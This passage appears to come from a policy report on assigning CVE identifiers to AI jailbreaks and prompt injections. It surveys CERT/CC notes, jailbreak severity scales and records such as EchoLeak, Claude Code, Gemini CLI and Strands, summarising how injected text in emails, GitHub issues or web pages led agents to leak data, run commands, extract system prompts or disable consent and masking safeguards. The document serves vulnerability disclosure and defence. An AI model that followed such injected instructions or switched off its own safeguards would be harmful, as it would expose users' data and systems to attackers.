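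David Kuszmar, who found the jailbreak in November 2024, had trouble reporting it. According to SC Media, he went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. heise online's *ChatGPT* differs slightly, reporting that OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform for vulnerability reports. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published six weeks later. By then OpenAI had mitigated the problem. A spokesperson thanked Kuszmar and said the company was working to make its models more robust against "exploits, including jailbreaks".

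One detail of CERT/CC's testing bears on rule 4.1.6. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt, displayed a message that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. Some part of the service had evidently detected that the request was forbidden, so the failure lay in what the service did next. That looks more like an implementation fault than the ordinary imperfection of a filter, although CERT/CC does not discuss the distinction.

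The second note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211), covers "Inception", which Kuszmar reported, and a jailbreak that Jacob Liddle reported. Inception affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI, and Liddle's jailbreak affected all of these except Meta AI. Jailbreaks that work on so many products also raise the problem of which product a record should name. CERT/CC considered the two jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their reach made an attack more likely.

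Only DeepSeek's reply appears in the note's list of suppliers. DeepSeek concluded that the model had hallucinated the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the researcher's example. It therefore regarded the problem as a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", though it promised to keep improving the model's protection. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception but names it among the affected services in the note's text. The list contains no statements from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI or X, although, according to the note's summary, various suppliers had provided statements and altered their services.

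DeepSeek's reply also points to a difficulty with evidence. A leaked file is easy to compare with the original, but a jailbroken model can make up convincing secrets, which an outsider often cannot check without the supplier's help.

Neither jailbreak seems to have received a CVE ID. The field for CVE IDs in CERT/CC's machine-readable record for Inception is empty. The equivalent record for Time Bandit, which CERT/CC reissued in July 2026, treats the two ways of carrying out the jailbreak as separate vulnerabilities and identifies both only by CERT/CC's own number. The notes show that a coordinator can publicly describe jailbreaks as vulnerabilities without CVE IDs. CERT/CC gives no reason for the missing IDs, so the notes are not rulings that jailbreaks don't qualify.

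### Three jailbreaks under both policies

Three hypothetical jailbreaks show where the policies differ in practice.

A user asks a chatbot for instructions it should refuse to give. He rewords the request forty times. The last version works, but the chatbot refuses when he sends it again.

Under the narrow policy, this jailbreak doesn't get an ID. The attacker is realistic enough, but he has only got past an imperfect safeguard, which rule 4.1.6 covers. His one success is also weak evidence of how often the attack would work for anyone else.

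Published test results already give people reason to expect occasional jailbreaks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds. In reports from November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.986<sup>50</sup>, or about 51%, for Astra and about 95% for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures, but an occasional success is unremarkable even when the rate per attempt is low.

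Taken literally, the broad policy would give this jailbreak an ID, because a model that sometimes explains how to make weapons has a security weakness. The more defensible version, which requires a specific flaw in a particular product, probably wouldn't, because the user has found another instance of a known property. The success rate describes that property better than a list of prompts that once worked.

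A company puts a filter in front of its chatbot. The model can read text in a certain encoding, a way of representing characters, but the filter cannot. A user who writes in that encoding gets answers on every subject the filter is supposed to block.

This flaw resembles a conventional bug. It works every time, it has an identifiable cause, and the company can fix it by decoding the text before checking it, then test the fix. Supporters of the broad policy would assign an ID if the filter blocks anything that affects security, such as requests for malware.

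Even with the second exception to rule 4.1.6, a CNA following the narrow policy has to find a security impact, because the exception requires a specific *vulnerability* in the implementation. If the filter only keeps the chatbot from swearing, the encoding flaw has no security impact. If a supplier sells the filter as a security product and claims that it inspects everything the model receives, the flaw makes that claim false for every customer who relies on it. Those customers could then use an ID to identify which version to replace. A filter that stops a chatbot from writing malware for its own users falls between these two cases, and the narrow policy gives no clear answer unless the developer has made the filter a boundary between different groups of users.

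Some jailbreaks bypass the safeguards on a restricted capability. Suppose a developer offers vetted security firms a model without most of its safeguards, and offers everyone else a restricted version. A member of the public then finds a way to make the restricted version reliably produce working exploits that only the vetted firms should be able to get.

The broad policy clearly supports an ID. The narrow policy does too, because the researcher can name the attacker, the way in and the boundary between vetted and unvetted users. A CNA could refuse on a literal reading of rule 4.1.6 if the safeguard is a classifier that is neither useless nor badly implemented. But that reading would let a supplier use a classifier as its access control and then avoid an ID because classifiers are imperfect. The words "for example" allow a CNA to assign an ID, which is the more sensible result.

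The researcher would have to show that she had obtained the restricted capability, not merely an answer from the safety margin. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would fail this test. A bypass could pass even if the capability were available elsewhere, though that would be considered when rating its severity. The test requires developers to say fairly precisely what they are restricting, because general descriptions of safeguards make it hard to prove that a boundary has failed.

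### Bounties and severity scales

In the meantime, developers mostly handle jailbreaks through their own channels. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also promised to monitor its main channels for such reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity.

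AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers still lack effective ways to report what they find. Kuszmar's experience with OpenAI supports this, though it dates from 2024. A private channel also helps other people less than a public record does. A company that builds a product on another developer's model may not learn of a jailbreak reported to that developer through a bounty.

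The reason for the secrecy is that any publicity encourages people to look for the jailbreak, even though a CVE record can describe its effects without giving the prompt. This matters more when the developer can make a jailbreak harder to perform but cannot be sure of having removed it.

Developers also need to decide which reports to deal with first, and since a jailbreak without a CVE record usually has no CVSS score, several groups have proposed scales of their own. Anthropic published a draft in the summer of 2026, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. It has four dimensions:

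1. *capability gain*, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has;
2. *breadth*, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
3. *ease of weaponisation*, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
4. *discoverability*, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

An assessor adds up the four scores to find the provisional level. She may then raise it, for instance if no fix is expected, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

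Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the level would be CJS-0, because attackers could already find the flaw with any scanner.

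0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, measures something quite different. According to Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, it uses a score out of 10 to standardise how it triages and discloses jailbreaks. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

where *V* is the share of tested suppliers that the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models, *R* is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and *F* is how fully the output delivers the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five suppliers and seven of ten models, covers two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%. The terms come to 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, which gives a score of 6.95.

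The formula does not account for what the attacker could have found elsewhere. If this jailbreak made models write an attack tool that anyone could already download, it would still score 6.95 with 0DIN but would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. A developer who wants to know how badly its safeguards are failing would probably prefer 0DIN's score, and a government deciding whether to intervene would prefer Anthropic's.

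The latest proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari's *Explained*. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026, closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each rated from zero to three. Capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as it would with no safeguards. A three for scope means the technique works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without a specific redesign.

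Capability gain again limits the overall rating. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic would score zero on capability gain if they could buy the same service on the black market. The forum stresses that a zero does not mean the jailbreak is harmless. It is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on that version before then.

Resilient Cyber, whose author helped found a rival scoring project at the security non-profit OWASP, criticizes Anthropic's approach on two grounds. First, the companies writing the scale are the ones whose models are being assessed, so outsiders may doubt its results. Second, the scale doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak may do little damage in a customer service chatbot and a great deal in a system that can change a company's servers without human approval.

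Even if developers agreed on a severity scale, they would still need common identifiers for the jailbreaks they rate. Two developers could receive the same jailbreak and give it the same rating, with no way of knowing it was the same one. A rating that depends on rival tools will also change as those tools improve, whereas a CVE ID stays with a flaw permanently.

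## Which prompt injections receive identifiers

The two jailbreaks that CERT/CC numbered do not seem to have CVE IDs, but a growing number of prompt injections do. Some of their records are much more detailed than others, so it helps to compare them on five points: who the attacker is, where the attacker's text enters the product, which security boundary it crosses, what the supplier changed to fix the flaw, and who assigned the ID.

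### Private data at GitLab and Microsoft

The boundary is easiest to identify when an assistant reveals private data. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), the official record of CVE-2024-3303, describes the flaw in one sentence, which is enough to show that someone could bypass the controls on who can read a private issue.

The attacker's identity and the place where his text entered are harder to learn from the description, but the severity score offers some clues. OpenCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) lists a score of 6.4, based on the assumption that the attacker had an ordinary account and that another user had to act before the attack would work. The attacker might, for example, have planted text where a colleague with access to private issues would later ask the assistant to read it.

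GitLab is a CNA and assigned the ID itself. It reserved the ID in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025, after releasing fixed versions for three release lines.

GitLab did the same for CVE-2026-96893 in October 2026. According to CIRCL, a logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and make it run commands that GitLab would attribute to other users. The boundary here is between one user's identity and another's. A GitLab employee found the flaw, so the company could have fixed it privately. It published a record anyway, as rule 4.2.2 recommends when customers need to act.

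EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a real counterpart to the email assistant example, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draw on a company's emails and files. If an attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions, Copilot could leak the organisation's data without the employee clicking on anything. According to the security site BeyondMachines, researchers called this an "LLM Scope Violation" because the model handled data that the attacker's text should not have been able to reach.

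Microsoft assigned EchoLeak an identifier even though it fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported a severity score of 9.3 and no evidence of malicious use. The identifier's record, which GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces, has a tag for services that exist only on the supplier's servers and a dash in place of a version number. It also includes CISA's assessment that attackers could automate the attack.

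EchoLeak would get an ID under either policy, but its record falls short of what supporters of the narrow policy want. Microsoft's description names the product and the effect, that an unauthorised attacker could disclose information over a network, but doesn't mention email. Security teams had to look elsewhere to learn how the injected text got in, as they did with the first GitLab flaw. CNAs evidently assign IDs to some attacks that cross a clear boundary even when the record doesn't explain the attack path.

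### Three coding agents

Coding agents are AI programs that read and change software and can run commands. In August 2026, the security company Novee presented attacks on three of them at the Black Hat USA conference: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that an attacker could start each attack with a single GitHub issue, which a stranger can open on a public project. Many projects have an agent sort new issues automatically, so it may read the stranger's text before any employee does. Novee ran the attacks on the suppliers' own projects in their default configurations.

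In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged, who did the research, calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". He places the vulnerabilities in the harness, the software around the model that holds its permissions and carries out its commands. The harness might approve a command because it looks safe, then publish the output by default. Neither step is wrong on its own, but together they give a stranger the company's secrets.

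The three agents have similar flaws but very different records.

According to the official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code could fetch pages from a pre-approved website without asking the user. Because outsiders can host files on that site, an attacker who got the model to read their text could use the agent's requests to the site to steal files, passwords or command output. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. It was assigned CVE-2026-54316 and a severity score of 6.0 (medium).

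Underhill writes that Anthropic assigned the ID, but the record lists GitHub as the CNA. The accounts are probably compatible, because the record cites an advisory in Anthropic's GitHub project, and GitHub assigns IDs for projects that request them through its advisories.

The record for CVE-2026-54316 covers only the data leak, which is part of what Novee found. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News counts three flaws in Claude Code and gives an ID for one. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a flaw that let hidden instructions in an issue run code on the machine handling the workflow, and treats the data leak as a later discovery. Underhill's summary table puts the code execution in the same row as CVE-2026-54316. A reader who looked up the ID after seeing such a summary would find a less serious flaw than they expected.

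Meged reported his findings to Anthropic over several rounds. Each patch closed the hole he had reported and showed him where to look next. Anthropic paid him every time. He thinks the payments were fair but worries that paying for each bypass separately makes the problem look solved when the underlying exposure remains. CVE IDs have the same limitation. Each round might have justified its own ID because each had its own fix, but no single record would describe the design problem behind them all.

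Google published a GitHub advisory for a flaw in Gemini CLI on 24 April 2026, with the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported soon afterwards that the flaw had no CVE ID. Google Cloud reserved one, CVE-2026-12537, on 17 June and published it a week later, according to Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). A security team that tracked only CVE IDs could have missed the flaw for two months.

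The CVE record describes an attack that hardly resembles prompt injection, because it works without fooling a model. An attacker could supply a malicious configuration file, and Gemini CLI would run commands from it on the host machine before starting its sandbox, the isolated area meant to contain the agent. This happened because Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in whenever it ran without a person present. The same advisory included Meged's finding that the agent failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set. According to Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, the update changed both folder trust and the handling of permitted tools, and could disrupt some customers' existing workflows.

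The scores for this flaw are also inconsistent. The GitHub advisory gives it 10.0 under CVSS 3.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 10.0 under CVSS 4.0 but 7.8 under CVSS 3.

**Codex.** Some workflows run Codex several times in the same folder. Novee found that an attacker's text in an issue could make one run change an instruction file that the next run would trust. According to Underhill, OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented the file as untrusted input. None of the reports on Novee's research mentions a CVE ID for this flaw.

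One possible reason is that OpenAI changed a workflow and some documentation, whereas a CVE record normally identifies an affected version of a product. But Mynavi News attributes the flaw to a mistake in how Codex determines which files to make read-only, and Help Net Security notes that every copy of the program includes the sandbox. SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public projects, so other organisations also needed to know about the flaw. On that evidence, the flaw qualifies under both policies.

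A comparable flaw in another coding agent, DeepSeek-Reasonix, does have an ID, CVE-2026-123653. The CVE record links to a report of prompt injection through an instructions file with the same name as the one in Codex. The supplier released a fixed version, and VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, assigned the ID.

### Safeguards that a prompt could switch off

If a supplier requires an agent to get a person's approval before it does anything dangerous, the approval step becomes a security boundary, and a way to bypass it is itself a flaw.

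Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is a collection of ready-made functions that developers can add to their agents. One function asks a person for consent before running Python code. According to the CIRCL record of CVE-2026-78379, an attacker could use a crafted prompt to bypass the consent step and run any code on the agent's host. Amazon assigned the ID in August 2026, scored the flaw 9.2 under CVSS 4.0, and told users to upgrade to version 0.8.5.

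Two months later, Amazon published CVE-2026-115415, which concerns a function that displays the host's settings. The function normally masks passwords and keys, but a crafted prompt could turn the masking off. Amazon advised users to upgrade and to replace any credentials the agent could have read.

In both cases, text sent to the model could make it disable the safeguard meant to restrain it. An engineer can fix this without retraining the model, by preventing it from changing the safeguard's setting. These are among the clearest cases for the narrow policy, because the supplier offered a consent step and so explicitly promised that the agent would not take certain actions without consent.

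Amazon's descriptions are less clear about the attacker, referring only to "remote actors" and a crafted prompt. A laptop owner who tricks her own agent into running code without her consent gains nothing, because she could have run the code herself. The flaw matters when the prompt comes from someone else, perhaps through a web page the agent reads, or when a company lets outsiders use an agent that runs on its servers. The score for the consent flaw assumes an attacker who needs neither an account nor any action by the victim, but whether this is realistic depends on how each developer uses the function.

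The open-source agents Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha had no consent step to bypass and ran the model's commands without asking for approval. Instructions planted in a web page could therefore make Vibe-Trading run commands with full control of the system. LangAlpha ran commands in a sandbox, but an attacker could still steal the passwords and keys stored there. VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-114107 and CVE-2026-109440 to these flaws and scored both 8.7.

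The CVE definition covers *implicit* security policies, so an attacker can cross a security boundary even if the supplier never promised to check the model's commands. Somebody who installs an agent to read web pages does not expect whoever wrote those pages to control their computer. If the definition covered only explicit policies, a supplier could avoid IDs by leaving out safeguards altogether.

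### A working pattern and its exceptions

| Flaw | Attacker | Entry point | Boundary | Fix | ID assigned by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | User with an ordinary account | Not in the description | Access to private issues | New versions | GitLab |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Anyone who can email the victim | Email | Access to an organisation's data | Change on Microsoft's servers | Microsoft |
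| Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316 | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Untrusted text, such as a GitHub issue | User's control over what leaves the machine | Version 2.1.163 | GitHub |
| Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 | Outsider without privileges | Configuration file | Control of the host machine | Version 0.39.1 | Google Cloud |
| Codex | Anyone who can open an issue | GitHub issue | Control of the next run's instructions | Separate stages in OpenAI's workflow | No ID reported |
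| Strands, CVE-2026-78379 | Remote attacker | Prompt | Human consent to running code | Version 0.8.5 | Amazon |
| REMS, CVE-2026-126767 | Logged-in user | Chat | Secrecy of the system prompt | None listed | VulnCheck |

Apart from the REMS flaw, every flaw in the table with an ID let an outsider's input reach data, tools or code that they had no right to use. Every record lists an application, not a language model, as the affected product. So in practice, CNAs assign IDs to prompt injections that cross a trust boundary inside a particular application. This is close to the narrow policy and to NVIDIA's view of where IDs belong.

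Research on agent frameworks, the general-purpose software that developers use to build agents, supports the pattern. *Black Hat 2026* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a year of research by Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security firm Check Point into what an attacker can do after an injection succeeds. They disclosed eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks, including LangChain and Microsoft Agent Framework. All were familiar types of software flaw, such as those that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder or make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Programmers have known how to fix such flaws for about twenty years, and a CNA can assign IDs to them without deciding whether a model that follows injected instructions is itself vulnerable.

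However, most of these cases come from the CVE list, so they are better evidence of what CNAs accept than of what they reject. The Codex flaw fits the pattern but apparently has no ID. The same may be true of two of Novee's three findings in Claude Code. VibecodedThis, in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, reports that three suppliers paid for similar findings without assigning IDs. Keller's seven ChatGPT issues could also have leaked personal data. Crossing a trust boundary therefore seems almost necessary for an ID, but it isn't sufficient.

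Whether a prompt injection gets an ID may also depend on whether a CNA takes an interest in the case. The ten records at the top of CIRCL's list for CWE-1427, the weakness class for prompt injection, include four IDs from VulnCheck and one from VulDB, neither of which supplied the affected products. Amazon assigned two, and GitLab, GitHub and Johnson Controls assigned one each. A flaw in a small open-source agent may get an ID because an outside firm goes looking for it, while a similar flaw in a major supplier's product gets none.

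### A leaked system prompt

The REMS flaw is the hardest to fit the pattern. The attacker and the entry point are obvious, but the record lists no fixed version, and it is debatable whether the logged-in user who extracted the system prompt crossed a security boundary.

The user read text that the product kept hidden, which could count as an increase in his access. VulnCheck scored the flaw on this basis, assigning a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability.

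The argument against an identifier is that a system prompt may not deserve protection. Developers know that users often extract it, and Anthropic publishes its own. Whether REMS users were entitled to see the product's system prompt depends on what its supplier, OpsTree, intended. The record cites a public write-up, the product's web page and VulnCheck's advisory, but no statement from OpsTree. An outside company therefore inferred the security policy from the prompt being hidden. The word "implicit" in the CVE definition allows this.

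Under the broad policy, the flaw clearly gets an ID, because the leaked instructions help an attacker prepare further injections.

A supporter of the narrow policy would ask what those further injections could achieve. If one could make the assistant reveal another customer's data, that would be the flaw to record, and keeping the system prompt secret would be a poor defence against it. If none could reach anything valuable, knowing the prompt would be of little use to an attacker. Either way, the prompt itself is not the boundary that needs defending. The answer would change if the prompt contained confidential information, such as a password, but the record mentions only "internal orchestration instructions", so the narrow policy would probably refuse an ID.

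VulnCheck's decision is still defensible under rule 4.4.3, which favours assignment in doubtful cases, even if the flaw has little practical importance.

Severity scores do not separate the doubtful case from the clear ones. CVE-2026-123498 affects a component of Vikunja, a project and task management application. Someone with permission to edit a project could put instructions in its title, and a colleague's coding agent might then follow them and change the colleague's code or run commands. Although this clearly crosses a boundary between two people, VulnCheck scored it 2.1 under CVSS 4.0, compared with 5.3 for the REMS flaw. The Vikunja attack scores lower because it depends on particular conditions and some involvement by the victim, while REMS users could attack directly. A cut-off score meant to exclude trivial prompt injections could therefore exclude the Vikunja attack but keep the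 REMS prompt leak.

### The weakness class for prompt injection

One weakness class can apply to many IDs. The records for the consent and masking flaws in the Strands collection both cite CWE-1427, but the flaws have separate IDs because Amazon fixed them in different versions. A single record can also cite several weaknesses, and the one for Lavish, an editor for web documents, cites four. Lavish let any website read files on the user's computer and send prompts to the user's AI agent, mainly because its local server did not check who was making requests.

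According to CIRCL's copy of the CWE entry, two contributors sent in material on prompt injection in 2023, and Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024. The entry falls under CWE-77, the class for command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command that a program runs. The maintainers still mark the entry's status as "Incomplete".

For prevention, the entry advises developers to keep users' text separate from their own instructions. It also advises them to run each test several times, because a model's output varies, and to repeat the tests whenever they adopt a new model or the supplier updates the weights. Either change could make an application easier or harder to exploit, even if its own code stays the same.

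A flaw can keep its ID when its class changes, which is an advantage of assigning the ID before everyone agrees on the flaw's cause. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists EchoLeak under CWE-77. According to the change history in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711*, the class changed in February 2026 to CWE-74, a broader category for all injection flaws. Security teams with notes filed under CVE-2025-32711 did not have to do anything.

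CNAs do not apply CWE-1427 consistently. The records for EchoLeak, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all cite other weaknesses. Claude Code's record cites an overly permissive list of allowed inputs, exposure of sensitive information and a covert storage channel. These labels describe the fault in the harness more precisely than "prompt injection" would, and they identify something Anthropic could repair.

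Conversely, VulnCheck cites only CWE-1427 for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha. Its titles describe both cases as *indirect* prompt injection, which the mapping advice suggests may have a different root cause. Both agents also ran whatever commands the model produced, and a more familiar weakness could describe that behavior.

At least one record appears to cite the class by mistake. CVE-2026-106020 describes a Johnson Controls installer that searches folders in an order that lets an attacker make it load a malicious file. Apart from the name of the weakness, nothing in the record suggests that the installer uses a language model. CIRCL's total of 29 records is therefore too high by at least one, and it also leaves out several of the best-known prompt injections.

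### Counting AI flaws on the CVE list

Counting by weakness class misses so much that a researcher has to look at the records themselves. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, did this for about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, far too many to read by hand. He used a system of several AI agents arranged in what is called an actor-critic pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system sorted the records into three categories:

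1. flaws unrelated to AI;
2. traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, meaning the software and components from which people build AI products;
3. adversarial AI, meaning attacks directed at the AI itself.

It then matched the adversarial cases to a list of attack types published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The system judged roughly 2,000 records, about 1.57% of the total, relevant to AI. About two-thirds of these described conventional supply-chain flaws (about 1,340, or 1.05% of all records), and the rest described adversarial flaws (about 670, or 0.52%). Disclosures of adversarial flaws increased from 2024, though Maugeri found that some types of attack on the Institute's list were still underrepresented.

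Plugin4Shell is a more recent example of a supply-chain flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the security company AIR found it in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. The agents did not check that the plugin version they installed was the one reviewers had approved, so an attacker could substitute malicious code. The attacker gets the same access as the employee running the agent, without having to write a prompt.

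Maugeri's figures for the small categories are very sensitive to errors. If the system wrongly labelled just 0.1% of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 126 false cases, nearly a fifth of the category. An error rate of 0.5% would add about 630, almost as many as the system found in the whole category. The critic is meant to catch such errors, but two agents built on similar language models may make the same ones.

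Short descriptions can also cause the system to miss cases. The CVE description of the Gemini CLI flaw, for example, mentions a configuration file and an operating-system command but not that researchers had also attacked the agent through prompt injection. Maugeri recommends giving the system the full text of advisories and the related CWE entries, and using more advanced models.

Even a perfect classifier would count only the flaws that received IDs. A low share of adversarial flaws among them could mean that such flaws are rare, that few people look for them, or that CNAs seldom give them IDs. Maugeri's percentages therefore cannot show whether the narrow policy excludes too much.

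More recent figures suggest that prompt injection records are becoming more common but are still a tiny part of the list. At least ten of the 29 records citing CWE-1427 appeared between 25 August and 11 November 2026. Gamblin calculated a rate of 174 new IDs a day for early 2026. At that rate, CNAs would have assigned about 13,600 IDs in the same period, and those ten would be less than 0.1% of the total. Conventional flaws in AI products are far more numerous. Vuln.today listed roughly 695 CVE IDs for OpenClaw, which amount to about a third of all the AI-related records Maugeri's system found across five years.

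## Whether a record can name the affected product and the fix

CVE records for prompt injection usually name an application rather than the model. One explanation is that flaws in language models do not fit the record format. Suppliers change models without notice, so a CNA has no stable version to name. No patch removes the flaw, an exploit works only some of the time, and the same attack often works on many companies' models. If these were valid reasons to withhold an identifier, CNAs would have to leave out even serious flaws in models.

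The CVE rules allow for changing versions, missing patches and unreliable exploits. An attack that works on many products is harder to handle, because the CVE Numbering Authority has to decide how many vulnerabilities it involves.

### Versions, patches and unreliable exploits

Under rule 5.1.3, a record can identify the affected product with information "such as" names, versions and dates. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v3.0*, which applied in 2020, required an affected or fixed version. A CNA can now identify a hosted model by its name and the dates on which the attack worked. If nobody has tested a product, the CNA can list its status as "unknown" but should normally resolve this within a reasonable time.

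Many models have stable versions. A downloaded file of weights stays the same until somebody replaces it, and some suppliers give their hosted models dated names. For example, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of defences for AI agents, lists one of the models it tested as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The software around models can also change quickly. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, tracked 53 agent projects. Seven released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

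An application's flaw can depend on both the application's version and the model's. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims about agents give the versions of both the model and the surrounding software, along with the agent's permissions and the exact trust boundary. A CVE record can include all this in its description, but a scanner that compares version numbers won't take it into account. If the supplier changes the model but keeps the application's version number, the record may become wrong without anyone noticing.

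A flaw can receive an ID before a patch exists, because rule 4.2.7 also covers unfixed flaws. CNAs should assign IDs for products that suppliers have stopped maintaining, and must tag a record as "unsupported-when-assigned" if it covers only products that no longer receive fixes. Users can still isolate or replace an abandoned product, or a model with a flaw that nobody knows how to remove.

Retraining a model often fixes a flaw only partially, making an attack rarer without stopping it. Rule 4.2.8 lets a CNA give the remaining insecurity a new ID or keep the old one, but the rules do not specify how rare an attack must become before a version counts as fixed. Testing can only put an upper limit on the success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. Even that rate may be enough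 for a persistent attacker, and the result applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried. A record that gives the test and its result is therefore more informative than one that only lists a "fixed" version.

The rules do not require an exploit to work every time. Exploits for conventional software flaws can also be unreliable, for example when they depend on two operations happening in a particular order.

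### Counting flaws by whether they can be fixed separately

In the early years of CVE, analysts counted flaws largely by type. If one version of a program had five buffer overflows, in which overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, all five could share an ID. Analysts treated them as one conceptual mistake by the developer, who had forgotten that input might be too long. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a paper for the US Department of Homeland Security, proposed counting flaws separately if they could be fixed separately. Specialists had never agreed on how to define types, and HSSEDI expected the change to make assignment about 10% faster.

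The current rules call such flaws "independently fixable". Under the 2020 rules' definition, a vulnerability is independently fixable if someone could fix it without also fixing another reported vulnerability. It still qualifies if the supplier chooses to repair several flaws at once.

The old method would have grouped all prompt injection cases together, because each involves the same conceptual mistake of trusting a model to tell instructions from data. But the suppliers of two assistants can fix their products separately, and one supplier may have several flaws to fix in the same product. Under rule 4.2.11, different vulnerabilities that can be fixed independently should get different IDs.

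A CNA cannot always tell whether a product has one flaw or several. Suppose attackers can reach the email assistant through an email or a calendar invitation. If the flaw is that the assistant sends files without approval, there is one vulnerability, and an approval step fixes it. If the flaw is that the assistant passes strangers' text to the model unmarked, there may be two vulnerabilities, because the supplier could fix the email and calendar features separately. If the CNA is uncertain, it assigns a single ID under rule 4.2.12.

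The same rule limits the number of IDs for jailbreaks. If twenty wordings get past one model's refusals, nobody can be sure in advance which of them a round of retraining will stop. A CNA that considers these jailbreaks vulnerabilities should therefore give them a single ID.

Rule 4.2.13 covers a vulnerability that affects several products. If the products share the vulnerable code, the CNA must not assign more than one ID. If they do not share it, or the CNA is uncertain whether they do, the CNA should assign different IDs. Uncertainty about separate fixes, by contrast, leads to fewer IDs.

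The rule was written for code, so applying it to weights takes some interpretation. If many companies run identical copies of a downloaded model, a flaw in that model needs only one ID. Companies that trained their own models do not share weights, so a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots, like those in CERT/CC's notes, would normally need a separate ID for each model if it qualified.

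It can be unclear whether an adapted model is still the same product as the original. Many companies train a published model further, which changes some or all of its weights and may or may not remove the flaw. HSSEDI raised the same problem for conventional software, asking how much a product has to change before it counts as a different codebase. A CNA that cannot tell should assign separate IDs.

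The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation reads "independently fixable" more strictly, to mean that the flaw can be fixed by changing the affected product itself. The email assistant passes this test because its supplier can add an approval step. An application would fail if only the model's developer could correct the fault, even if the application's users were at risk.

### One hundred applications on one model

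If products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, the number of IDs under rule 4.2.14 depends on whether that functionality could have been used securely.

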